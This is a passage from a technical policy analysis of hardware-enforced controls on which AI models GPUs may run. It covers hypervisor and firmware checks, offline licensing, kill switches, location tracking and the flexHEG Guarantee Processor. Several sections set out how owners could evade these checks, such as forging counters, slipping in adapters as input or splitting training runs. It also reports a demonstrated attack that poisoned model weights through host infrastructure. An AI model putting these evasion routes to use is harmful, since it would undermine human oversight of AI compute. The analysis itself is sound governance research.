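On newer GPUs, the check would have to run inside the confidential virtual machine. The provider can still require the check, because the host loads the machine's first pages before the hardware encrypts them. These pages include digests that the rest of the image must match. The provider could compare the pages with those of an approved image that contains the check, and refuse to attach a GPU if they differ.

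Unlike key release, this rule also covers open-weight models, because the provider withholds the GPU instead of a decryption key. However, the customer would have to accept a locked image and could not edit the check. A company that serves one finished model might agree to that, but a research group that changes its software every day probably would not.

An arrangement based on Honeycomb's first monitor could be less restrictive. The monitor has more privilege than the guest's operating system, so the customer could keep administrator rights over that system without being able to alter the monitor. The provider would then need to approve only the monitor. All data for the GPU already passes through the monitor, which could hash the weights and place approved ones in read-only memory. It would also need to limit the amount of other data, or a customer could load a second model as ordinary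 input. A limit of a few gigabytes would block a 140 GB model but not a small adapter that changes an approved model.

Nobody has tested this combination. On NVIDIA's GPUs, the driver in the guest's operating system manages the encrypted connection, so the monitor would have to take over that job. The monitor can also read everything that the TEE hides from the provider, so the customer would need reassurance. Publishing the monitor's source code and letting the customer verify its measurement would help.

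Attacks that forge attestation reports are a smaller problem here than for a rule meant to constrain the machine's owner. They require control of the host, which belongs to the provider, and the provider wants the check to work. The attacks would become a serious problem again if a regulator used the same reports to confirm that the provider was applying the check.

### Who controls the hypervisor

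The hypervisor is a good place for a cloud provider to enforce a rule on customers. A customer with full administrator rights in a virtual machine cannot change the hypervisor, and an intruder who takes over that machine would still have to break out of it to reach the hypervisor. A regulator could supervise a limited number of providers instead of every user. But the rule would not bind the provider's own staff, who could exempt the company's jobs.

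A hypervisor check would also miss customers who rent a whole physical server without the provider's hypervisor. On such machines, some clouds give the hypervisor's duties to a network card, so the check would move to the card's separate processor.

The owner of a private server can remove the hypervisor or install one without the check. Secure boot does not prevent this if the owner can add keys or turn it off. ASGARD depends on a manufacturer's lock for the same reason. If the owner unlocks the device, the protected model will not start, but the design does not stop the NPU from running other models. To enforce the check against a server's owner, the GPU's own firmware or circuits would have to refuse work until the GPU had verified that an approved hypervisor was running.

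## What does a check in the accelerator's own firmware gain and lose?

The owner of a server can rewrite the kernel driver and delete the hypervisor, but cannot produce the signature that an NVIDIA GPU requires before it runs firmware. Firmware is therefore the first layer where an execution check could constrain the owner, and NVIDIA could add one without making a new chip. The main technical weakness is that the firmware prepares the GPU for jobs but doesn't appear to handle the jobs themselves. Everyone else would also have to trust NVIDIA, which keeps the firmware's source code secret and is the only company that can sign it.

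### The processors that manage a GPU

Besides its arithmetic units, a modern GPU has small processors that start the chip, assign its memory and handle security. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that each NVIDIA GPU has 10 to 40 such cores, based on an open processor design called RISC-V. Gu and colleagues describe three management processors on the H100:

| Processor | What it does | Software that communicates with it |
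|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Verifies the GSP's firmware at start-up | Kernel driver |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Initialises the GPU and manages its resources | Kernel driver only |
| SEC2 | Verifies and decrypts data in confidential mode, erases memory and apparently signs attestation reports | Kernel driver and CUDA's user-space library |

The GSP is the most promising place for an execution check. According to Petrie and Aarne, it has "full access to everything in the GPU", including the memory controllers. It could in principle read a model's weights, compute their digest and stop the GPU if the digest is not on the allowlist.

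The GSP does not permanently store its main program. The kernel driver supplies a fresh copy at each start, in a sequence that Gu and colleagues reconstructed:

1. The driver unpacks two programs, a small loader and a much larger resource manager, and puts them in the host's memory.
2. It tells the FSP where the loader is and passes on the loader's digest and signature.
3. The FSP copies the loader, verifies NVIDIA's signature and starts it.
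4. The loader copies the resource manager into GPU memory, verifies it and starts it on the GSP.

In steps 3 and 4 the GPU verifies its own copy, so changing the host's copy afterwards has no effect. NVIDIA could add the comparison logic to the resource manager, where this sequence would protect it at every start.

Much less is known about whether the code is free of mistakes. Petrie and Aarne write that the security logic on these processors "appears to be formally verified", but do not specify which properties the proofs cover. Even a proof that the FSP checks signatures correctly would not rule out errors in the resource manager, where the execution check would run.

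### Set-up requests and individual jobs

Two studies together indicate that the GSP does not handle every job. Gu and colleagues found that the GSP communicates only with the kernel driver, and Yan and colleagues showed that CUDA's library bypasses this driver when it submits work. The GSP therefore receives requests to create a channel or reserve memory, but apparently not the GPU kernels that later run in the channel.

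The amount of data that passes through the GSP supports this conclusion. Gu and colleagues recorded all 4,394 memory transfers between the host and the GSP over the life of one confidential virtual machine. The transfers they timed ranged from 8 to 4,096 bytes. Even if all 4,394 had been 4,096 bytes, they would have carried only about 18 MB in total, far less than the 140 GB of weights in the earlier examples, which separate copy engines move.

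AMD's firmware is somewhat more directly involved in the work the accelerator runs. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it keeps the list of queues to run, but applications fill those queues themselves.

In NVIDIA's confidential mode, SEC2 checks some submitted commands before the GPU executes them. Software in the customer's virtual machine attaches a tag computed with a secret session key, and SEC2 verifies the tag. This protects the customer from a dishonest host, but it would not restrain the customer, whose virtual machine has the key and can tag any command.

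SEC2 also seems to check mainly the first steps. In the part of the driver that Gu and colleagues could examine, the tagged commands open 16 more pairs of channels, which then decrypt and run work themselves. NVIDIA does not publish the CUDA library's source code, so the researchers could only speculate that SEC2 also verifies the launch settings for ordinary CUDA jobs.

A firmware check could still refuse to create a channel until the user presents an approved model. But as with the same check in the kernel driver, the user could load a different model once the channel exists. NVIDIA could instead send every launch through the GSP, if the hardware allows it. The 80-layer model from the earlier examples launches 8,000 GPU kernels a second, so the GSP would have 125 microseconds for each launch, less the time its other work takes.

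### What firmware adds

The strongest reason to put the check in firmware is that it applies whichever driver the owner chooses. According to a commit message quoted in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, NVIDIA's resource manager is split between the host's processor and the GSP. The owner can rewrite the host's part but not the GSP's. Even Nouveau, the independent Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs, can use NVIDIA's GSP firmware. If a GPU needs that firmware to work, an owner who deleted the check from the kernel driver would still have to get past the one in the GSP.

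NVIDIA uses the GSP by default on every GPU generation since Turing (2018), but documents a driver setting that turns the GSP firmware off on some GPUs. The driver, which the host's administrator can modify, then does the firmware's work. NVIDIA would have to remove this option on any GPU that relied on a firmware check. It has in effect done so on Blackwell and later GPUs, because they work only with the open kernel driver, which requires the GSP.

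A firmware check would stay with the GPU if someone sold it, moved it to another country or installed it in a private server. It would also cover cloud customers who rent a whole physical machine without the provider's hypervisor.

NVIDIA could add the check to GPUs it has already sold, because new GSP firmware comes with driver releases. Petrie (2024) estimates in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* that a simple licensing mechanism would take about three months to reach a proof of concept and six months to become robust. A check that compares models would take longer to build, since Petrie's mechanism only has to turn a chip on or off.

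Owners would have to be persuaded or compelled to install the update. Petrie suggests that governments could require it by law, make it a condition of easier export approval for future purchases, or let NVIDIA tie it to the warranty. None of these incentives would affect someone who bought a used server and does not plan to buy another GPU. Once the update is installed, rollback protection would keep owners from returning to older firmware.

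Even perfectly protected firmware would not be enough, because in ordinary mode the host's administrator could replace the weights in GPU memory after the GSP had approved them. Confidential mode blocks most of this access. Gu and colleagues tried to read about 4.2 million register locations on an H100 in each mode. In ordinary mode, about 333,000 returned a value other than zero or an error, while in confidential mode only 1,042 did. A firmware check would need a similar barrier that the owner could not switch off. NVIDIA would also have to explain what those 1,042 registers do, since it publishes no description of them.

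### Secret code on a small processor

Outsiders cannot read the firmware's source code. Phoronix reports that NVIDIA's release of GSP firmware for Linux contained 62 MB of compiled files for several generations of GPU. Anderson's standard for a security mechanism was that engineers should be able to analyse all of it, but outside engineers would have only the compiled files to work from.

The secrecy already makes basic facts hard to establish. NVIDIA said in a 2023 talk that the FSP sets up confidential mode and signs attestation reports, but its patents describe SEC2 doing this. Gu and colleagues could not determine which was right. They note that the answer doesn't matter to a customer who trusts both processors. A foreign government trying to decide whether the firmware contained a back door would need to know much more.

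Petrie and Aarne note that auditors may find it harder to verify firmware on a proprietary chip than on a dedicated processor, whose design could be public. NVIDIA could show its source code to selected inspectors, but the inspectors would also have to confirm that the signed firmware came from that code.

The management processors also have little computing power compared with the work they would have to check. If the GSP could hash 100 MB a second, which is only a guess for a processor of this type, hashing the 140 GB model would take about 23 minutes. Hashing random samples would be more practical, since the 300 blocks from the earlier example would take under 13 seconds.

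The GPU's arithmetic units could hash the whole model in a second or two. The GSP would start a signed hashing program on them, block other programs until it finished, and compare only the final digest. This would be fast enough to do when a model loads, but the GSP would need to know where in memory the weights are. If the user supplies the addresses, the user could point to an approved copy and run a different model.

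Repeating the computation is even less feasible. Petrie and Aarne would like a checking processor that can repeat the work of one of the 192 arithmetic clusters on a Blackwell chip. That would take about half a percent of the chip's computing power, which is a lot for a processor built to manage the GPU.

### One company's signature

An NVIDIA GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so its owner can't replace the check. But anyone who obtained the signing key could produce firmware without the check. Petrie points out that an attacker might not need the key, because an employee could be persuaded to add a back door to an official release. NVIDIA could also release firmware with a faulty check by mistake. In 2021, it accidentally signed a driver that lacked part of its mining limiter.

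A court or government with authority over NVIDIA could order it to sign a particular firmware version. This may be acceptable for a domestic rule, since the same government would probably write it. Two rival states could not both rely on such a check, because only one of them would have this power.

Requiring several signatures would not solve this on current GPUs, because their permanent boot code looks for NVIDIA's alone.

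### Firmware that needs a licence to keep running

A simpler use of firmware is to make the GPU stop unless someone regularly authorises it to continue. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of work. After that, the GPU shuts down or slows until the operator gets another licence. The method is called offline licensing because the chip doesn't need a permanent connection to the regulator.

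Petrie worked out a version for existing chips. Each licence is a small file that contains the chip's identification number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, all signed by a regulator. After secure boot, the firmware handles it as follows:

1. It confirms that the licence is for this chip, that the signature is valid and that the licence number is higher than any used before.
2. It records the number in secure memory, so that the owner cannot use the licence again.
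3. It adds the allowance to a meter and lets the GPU work normally.
4. It reduces the meter as the clock runs. At zero, the GPU halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last about 5.8 days at an assumed 2 GHz. If 4 million GPUs ran continuously, the regulator would have to issue about 690,000 licences a day, so software would have to issue nearly all of them.

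The secure memory is a more awkward constraint because it limits how many licences a GPU can use. Fuses are the safest place to record used licences, but Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and one fuse per licence, a GPU using 5.8-day licences would run out after 19 months. For the fuses to last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days. Switching the GPU off also cancels the rest of its licence, so 100 restarts would use up the fuses however long the licences were.

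Petrie offers an alternative that needs no such record. At each start, the GPU produces a request containing a random number, and the regulator signs that exact request. An old approval fails because it contains a different random number. However, every restart has to wait for the regulator's signature, which could delay the recovery of a large cluster after a power cut.

Owners would want to keep a few spare licences in case the regulator's service failed. But an owner with three spare 5.8-day licences could keep using the chip for more than two weeks after the regulator stopped issuing licences. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for a signed statement that the chip has used its earlier licences before they grant more.

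The GPU runs any model while its licence lasts, so Petrie and Aarne propose renewing licences only if auditors have received evidence that past work followed the rules. If the evidence revealed that someone had run a forbidden model, they would lose the use of the GPU when the current licence expired. The model could keep running until then, and a few days would be enough for many kinds of misuse.

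The regulator's authority would also depend on NVIDIA. In Petrie's design, the firmware contains the regulator's public key, and NVIDIA's signature protects that key from alteration. NVIDIA could therefore sign new firmware that contains a different regulator's key or requires no licence. Petrie recommends that several regulators sign each licence, for example two thirds of an approved group, and that NVIDIA not decide who gets one. Those measures guard against a dishonest or careless regulator, but NVIDIA could still sign firmware that bypasses them.

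Ansari describes a later proposal by Petrie that would not depend on firmware. The manufacturer would scatter thousands of small circuits across the chip, and each would check the licence and switch off the logic around it if the licence had run out. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An owner would have to defeat the circuits one by one. Only new chips would have them, though, and Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years.

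### The argument over kill switches

Supporters of these mechanisms want a way to apply agreed rules to chips after they are sold. *Superintelligence Strategy (2025)* proposes that AI chips report their location, require periodic authorisation and lock themselves if someone tampers with them. It presents these features as a way to supplement export controls by reducing the number of working smuggled chips, even without perfect security. Petrie adds that regulators could delay licences for everyone if a new AI system turned out to be very dangerous.

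NVIDIA rejected built-in controls in August 2025, days after China's internet regulator summoned the company over suspected back doors in its H20 chips. In a blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that NVIDIA's GPUs had no kill switches or back doors and should not have them. He argued that any such feature would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers soon found security flaws. Reber did not object to optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature.

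The objection is a strong one against licensing. A thief who took the regulator's key could issue licences to smugglers, and an attacker who blocked the licensing service could stop every GPU whose licence expired. Hospitals and power companies that use AI would face the same risk, although the rule was not aimed at them. Requiring several signatures on each licence would make theft harder but would not prevent an outage.

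It is less convincing as a description of today's GPUs. NVIDIA already signs the code for a processor with full access to the chip, so it could distribute a kill switch in a driver update, and buyers already trust it not to. A licensing scheme would make that power explicit and give part of it to a regulator. Unlike a secret back door, the scheme could be public, and owners could read the conditions before they bought the chip. But owners would lose the ability to refuse, which Reber's post treats as essential and which advocates of enforcement specifically want to remove.

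Foreign buyers might reasonably care more about who holds the keys than about whether the mechanism is secret. A Chinese company has little reason to prefer a documented American switch to a hidden one, beyond knowing that the switch exists.

### What US rules require so far

American policy has focused on where chips are and who uses them. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way to verify their location within 180 days of enactment. As introduced, it would also require exporters to report chips that end up in the wrong place and the government to study further security mechanisms. It would not require chips to check the models they run.

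Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department has required exporters to get a licence before shipping advanced accelerators to any data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies in countries barred from buying the chips, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. On 30 November, NVIDIA said it was applying these rules worldwide and supported efforts in Congress to write them into law. The rules therefore still depended on the department's existing powers, and a future administration could change them more easily than a law.

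Congress is also considering which chips companies may export and in what quantities. NVIDIA says it trusts Congress to set such limits. An export limit applies before the sale, so it needs no mechanism in the chip.

### Fleet Intelligence

In the same announcement, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets them prove the identity and location of their GPUs in Commerce Department audits. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about 2.5% of the estimated number NVIDIA shipped in 2023 alone. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement.

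This is a clear change from when the tool was introduced, when customers could choose whether to install it. It is also closer to the controls that NVIDIA opposed in 2025, although it does not let the company switch off a GPU.

Fleet Intelligence runs on the host, not in the GPU's firmware. In its *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, NVIDIA tells customers to install a "host-based agent", a background program that sends data to NVIDIA's online service. NVIDIA's published description of the agent (2026) lists measurements such as power, temperature, clock speed, memory use and errors, along with driver and CUDA versions, but not digests of models or GPU kernels. NVIDIA also says the software cannot change how a GPU is configured or operates.

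According to NVIDIA, the service also uses attestation to confirm the GPU's integrity. The attestation comes from the GPU itself and is the part an owner would find hardest to fake. Converge Digest reports that this check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. For an H100, from the older Hopper generation, the service has to rely on what the host's software sends.

Location checks are less precise than identity checks. Voltgrid News cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That could reveal that a GPU had been shipped to another continent, but could not reliably distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, names those two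 countries as places where the remote-access rules matter most.

An owner with administrator rights can remove the Fleet Intelligence agent, and the GPU will keep working. The incentive to keep the agent installed is commercial, because a cloud company that stopped reporting would risk losing access to NVIDIA's next products. By contrast, firmware that required a licence would stop the GPU from working without one. Fleet Intelligence is therefore a verification tool, and even an accurate report could describe a GPU running a forbidden model.

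### The missing usage log

A regulator might be able to learn more from the GPU's own counters. Ansari notes that an H100 already counts arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. But its designers meant these counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware's interfaces. Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest way to measure usage and the weakest against a determined opponent.

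*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) finds that the H100 has no sealed log of its use. An administrator on the host can reset its counters, forge their values or stop them from reporting. The utilisation figures that Fleet Intelligence collects are therefore less trustworthy than the GPU's signed identity.

Monfared and colleagues tested a way to estimate usage without trusting the host or the firmware. A remote party regularly sends the GPU a new puzzle and times the answer. A GPU that is busy with other work takes longer to answer. For example, if the limit is an average of 2 seconds per puzzle, a GPU that takes 260 seconds to answer 100 puzzles fails the test because it averages 2.6 seconds.

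Monfared and colleagues used several kinds of puzzle, because each occupies a different part of the chip. Some require a large parallel search or a long series of steps that the GPU cannot do in parallel. Others consist of matrix multiplications, which account for more than 90% of the arithmetic in language models, or test whether data is in the GPU's memory. The puzzles use electricity and computing time that the owner would rather use for other work. They describe the results as indications, not proof. The timing also does not show which model is keeping the GPU busy.

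NVIDIA could improve on this with firmware that kept and signed its own totals, but the totals would look the same for an altered model as for the original.

### When the host changes the model

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration of what can happen when an intruder controls the infrastructure around a model. NVIDIA took part in the work, according to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026). The demonstrated attack affected the firmware and software of the computers that run the model. Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that the host machine was the easiest target.

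The Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two cases in which the attack changed a model's answers. In one, altered weights made the model give a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, the model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking medical help. Eclypsium says the problem is not limited to NVIDIA's products. NVIDIA replied that strong protection of memory access blocks such attacks.

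The demonstration is a good argument for checking weights inside the GPU, after the host has finished handling them. A signature check on the model's files would have accepted the original files and missed any later change to the weights. Firmware that sampled GPU memory while the model ran might have detected the change, but could have missed it if the intruder altered only a few blocks, which may be enough to change a few answers.

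In this case, the owner is the victim and would welcome the check. If the owner had altered the model deliberately, the firmware would have to detect the change and stop the GPU without the owner's help.

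## Would a separate processor in front of the accelerator do better?

An execution check in NVIDIA's firmware has two main weaknesses: individual jobs appear to bypass the firmware, and outsiders cannot read its source code. A separate processor between the accelerator and the rest of the machine could avoid both problems. Every job would have to pass through it, and its maker could publish the whole design without revealing how the accelerator works. But this would require new hardware, and the version easiest to add to existing servers would miss jobs that run inside a single server.

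### The Guarantee Processor and the interlock

The most detailed proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, came up with the concept. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) gives an interim design, and Petrie and Aarne worked out the engineering options in April 2025.

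The design has two parts. The Guarantee Processor is a small general-purpose computer that collects information about the accelerator's work and tests it against a set of rules. A tamper-responding enclosure surrounds both the processor and the accelerator, so that the owner cannot simply disconnect the processor. Petrie and Aarne keep the two parts independent so that different organisations can make them.

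In the strongest version, the Guarantee Processor controls an "interlock", a component on the accelerator's main data path. All data and instructions must pass through the interlock to reach the accelerator. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, describes a processor that "blocks the execution of code that hasn't been checked" against the current policies, which makes it an execution check. For the 140 GB model from the earlier examples, such a check could work as follows:

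1. The host sends the weights, the GPU kernels and the commands to the interlock.
2. The Guarantee Processor hashes each 4 MiB block of weights and tests it against the approved root. With a hash tree, the interlock needs to hold only one block at a time.
3. It compares the GPU kernels with an allowlist in the same way.
4. The interlock passes approved material to the accelerator and discards the rest.
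5. It encrypts and authenticates the results on their way out, so that other devices can confirm where they came from.

The processor's maker could publish both the circuit design and the code. Auditors could then pick chips at random, scan them and compare the scans with the published design. Petrie and Aarne also suggest running the same instructions on three processors from different manufacturers and using the majority result, so that a back door in one would have no effect.

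Dalrymple wants the design to protect the owner as well. A governing authority could stop certain computations, but it could not use the hardware to read or alter the owner's data. The policies would be public, with no secret way to shut down someone's work. The device could receive new policies as often as every ten minutes over a one-way link, so it would never have to send anything back.

In Dalrymple's original vision, the chips would enforce the rules by themselves, and no authority would need to know who owned them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) considers this probably infeasible, at least in early versions. A chip cannot determine whether someone is searching for software flaws to repair them or to exploit them. Complete confidence in a new enclosure would also be unjustified, so inspectors would have to visit the chips,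 which requires a register of owners and locations. The revised proposal therefore also allows devices that only verify what ran and leave enforcement to people.

### Treating the accelerator as a black box

An accelerator behind an interlock can compute only on data that the interlock has let in, and nobody outside can use a result until the interlock lets it out. The verifier therefore has much less need to understand the accelerator's circuits or trust its firmware. This should make the check easier to adapt to a new accelerator, and the manufacturer would have to disclose less. Monfared and colleagues list the variety of accelerators and the lack of standard measurement interfaces among the obstacles to hardware-based governance, so easier adaptation would be an advantage.

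However, like a check in the kernel driver, the Guarantee Processor could record many GPU commands without being able to interpret them. It would also need rules about what each program may receive, because otherwise a small adapter could be loaded as ordinary input.

The accelerator might also deviate from its instructions. The Guarantee Processor could recompute random parts of the results, as it would for a declared compute graph, but it would need to be fairly powerful and have access to the intermediate data.

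With confidential computing enabled, an interlock would receive only ciphertext, as a hypervisor does, unless the interlock took part in the key exchange. On NVIDIA's GPUs, taking part would require NVIDIA's help.

### Controlling a cluster

A single accelerator in a large training run appears to do ordinary matrix multiplications. The traffic between accelerators reveals more about the whole job, and an interlock can control that traffic by controlling the encryption keys:

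1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. Each Guarantee Processor asks a governing service for permission and for the recipients' public keys. In a decentralised version, it finds the keys in a local table.
3. It creates a random session key and encrypts a copy for each approved recipient.
4. The recipients decrypt the session key and use it to read the sender's data.

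A device that is not on the list cannot read the data it receives, so the governing service could limit the size of a cluster. Each sender uses one key for all its recipients because AI jobs often send the same data to many accelerators. But this means an attacker who compromised one device could read or forge the traffic of every sender whose key that device held.

The interlocks could also enforce a limit on the total arithmetic used to train a model, without identifying the model. Each interlock keeps a list of the accelerators that have contributed to its data, with a count of operations for each. It attaches this list to everything it sends. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own list and keeps the higher count for any accelerator on both lists.

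Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the interlocks kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. With a separate entry for each accelerator, the total is correctly 3,000. A list covering a million accelerators would take about 30 MB.

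A developer could try to evade the limit by stopping just below it, saving the weights and loading them into a "new" job as outside data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor inspect outside data or that the interlock block large amounts of it until some months after someone registers its digest. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, a run of 10^27 operations would need ten sessions and nine waits, so it would take at least 27 months.

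The scheme still depends on a correct count from each accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest reading the count from the GPU's performance counters, working it out from the GPU's kernels or estimating it from power consumption. But an administrator can forge an H100's counters, so the scheme cannot treat the accelerator entirely as a black box.

### Where the processor could go

Petrie and Aarne compare several existing components that could hold the Guarantee Processor:

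| Site | What it could observe | How easily an owner could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator's die | The chip's internal state and its memory | Hard, because the signals stay inside the chip |
| In the accelerator's memory | Weights, intermediate results and changes to them | Hard, because the accelerator cannot work without this memory |
| In the network card | Traffic between servers, and possibly GPU memory | Easier, because some jobs never use the network and the owner may be able to falsify memory readings |
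| On the server's management module | Power use and the state of the board, and possibly GPU memory | Easiest, because the module is not on the main data path |

A processor on the die offers the best access, but the accelerator's manufacturer has to add it or release new firmware for one already there. Dalrymple says the original plan used a separate chip only because the first demonstration would involve an existing NVIDIA processor. In a later accelerator, the Guarantee Processor could be an isolated block on the same die.

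High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the accelerator's main chip, is an attractive alternative location because all leading accelerators use it and few companies can make it. A processor there could take snapshots of the weights and recompute randomly chosen results. However, today's high-bandwidth memory has little or no programmable computing ability. Major memory makers such as Samsung are trying to add some, mainly to improve efficiency.

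Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising site for a company other than the accelerator's manufacturer. Data-centre operators can replace these cards, and the newest ones already encrypt up to 100 GB per second and contain general-purpose processors. Amazon makes its own Nitro cards and uses them to keep customers' virtual machines apart. But large cloud companies have built their own systems for managing and encrypting network traffic, and replacing those would be expensive.

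A network card can act as an interlock only for data that crosses the network. An operator could load the 140 GB model from a drive inside the server and run it on that server's GPUs without any of the weights passing through the card. Even more data could bypass the card in NVIDIA's NVL72, which connects 72 Blackwell GPUs directly to one another. Even if each GPU had only the 80 GB of an H100, together they would hold 5,760 GB, enough for a very large model.

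The card could try to close this gap by reading GPU memory over the server's internal connections, though it would then be observing the job rather than blocking it. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might falsify these readings, because they pass through several other components. NVIDIA's confidential mode also prevents the card from taking them. A check in the network card therefore suits rules about large training runs, but it would do little about an altered open-weight model on a private server.

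The management module, which monitors things like power and temperature, is even easier to replace because the accelerator's performance hardly depends on it. For the same reason, the accelerator can keep working while the module receives false information.

### The cost of encryption

Encrypting everything that leaves the accelerator takes computing power, and the amount depends on where the interlock is. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimated the amount for an H100 using AES-GCM, a common method that both encrypts data and detects changes to it. Encryption with a 256-bit key applies 14 rounds of about four operations to each byte, which they round to 50. Detecting changes adds about half as many, for a total of 75 operations per byte.

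An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple 8-bit operations per second. The share needed for encryption is therefore

share = 75 × bytes per second ÷ (1.98 × 10^15).

| Traffic to encrypt | Bytes per second | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 × 10^9 | 11% |
| Between GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection | 900 × 10^9 | 3% |
| Over PCIe, the connection to the host and the wider network | 128 × 10^9 | 0.5% |

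Petrie and Aarne mistakenly show the memory bandwidth in their PCIe calculation, but the 128 GB per second they give elsewhere produces their result of 0.5%.

These figures are a better guide to the circuitry and energy required than to the slowdown a user would notice. The H100 reaches 1.98 × 10^15 operations only in matrix multiplication, and the circuits that do it cannot run AES. In practice, a designer would add dedicated encryption circuits. NVIDIA has since done this for traffic between Blackwell GPUs, so the middle row is no longer a serious obstacle.

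Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally accept an extra cost of 1% to 2%, or 5% if regulations required it. They suggest a limit of 20% for measures with high-level support. By these limits, encrypting PCIe traffic is normally acceptable, encrypting NVLink traffic is acceptable if regulations require it, and encrypting memory traffic would need high-level support.

Another option is to authenticate only a secret, random selection of blocks. Checking one block in ten would cut the work to about a tenth. But the data would no longer be confidential, and an attacker who changed a single block would have a 90% chance of going undetected.

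### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that integrated hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips. They allow 1 to 4 years for manufacturers to add the processor to all leading accelerator designs, which is a rough guess because NVIDIA does not publish its design schedules. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on data from the research group Epoch AI, for the previous generation to stop being useful at the frontier of AI development.

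The estimate of the second period assumes that the world's stock of NVIDIA computing power keeps growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year. After 2.7 years, the stock would be 9.5 times as large, and the chips that existed at the start would provide about 11% of the total. After 3.9 years, they would provide about 4%. If growth slowed, perhaps for lack of electricity, the old chips would matter for longer.

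The timeline starts when a manufacturer begins serious work, so one that began in December 2026 would reach this point between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for deployment by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for the rest of the decade.

Adding components to existing accelerators could be faster, taking an estimated 2 to 4 years if integration is easy. If integration is hard, deployment has to wait for the manufacturers' next designs. The proposed independent project would have a budget of $10 million to $100 million. Its four parts (the enclosure, the processor, the record of computations and the automated checks) are estimated to need a total of 42 to 92 person-years, not counting the work of combining them.

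The old chips would still exist under either timetable. Petrie and colleagues accept that the design could govern only the most compute-intensive AI development. For new models, they propose encrypting the weights whenever they leave a protected device, so that only approved devices can run them. Like attested key release, this would not cover open-weight models.

### What engineers have built

Engineers have so far built only parts of the design. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of an accelerator's power consumption. An owner cannot easily falsify these measurements without altering the hardware, and the measuring device does not require the cooperation of the accelerator's manufacturer.

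*Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a similar experiment on a small NVIDIA computer. It uses the GPU's power and utilisation to estimate how much arithmetic a training run performed, without access to the developer's code or data. Such an estimate could help enforce a limit on training but could not identify the model.

Power draw is also a poor way to identify individual programs. Almusaddar and colleagues cite studies of small devices in which the useful signal was less than a thousandth as strong as the noise. The problem is worse on a GPU because it runs thousands of threads at once, and their effects on power draw overlap.

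*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) presents a Princeton undergraduate's design for a small circuit that disables or slows a GPU when an external monitor sends a valid 64-byte message. The circuit, which no software can switch off, watches data on its way to memory, authenticates the message with a secret key stored on the chip, and uses a counter to reject old messages.

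Forzani tested the circuit design on two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, but did not manufacture a chip. The cryptographic part would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area. Authenticating a message takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or 0.7 microseconds at an assumed 2 GHz. These results suggest that the ability to stop a GPU would take up almost no chip area.

The circuit does not decide which jobs to stop, so it would still need a Guarantee Processor or another monitor. It also lets the GPU run until a message arrives, so an owner could keep using the GPU by blocking the message, whereas a GPU that needs a licence stops when nobody renews the licence. Forzani tried hiding the message in ordinary sentences but found that statistical analysis could detect those sentences.

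The closest commercial product is Sentry, which NVIDIA (2026) introduced for BlueField-4, its network card with its own processor. Sentry monitors AI agents from outside the host, inspects their traffic and the host's memory, and can cut off an agent within milliseconds. The machine's operator sets the rules for agents' access to models, tools and data, so Sentry protects the owner without restricting what the owner can do.

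### Verification without a shared chip

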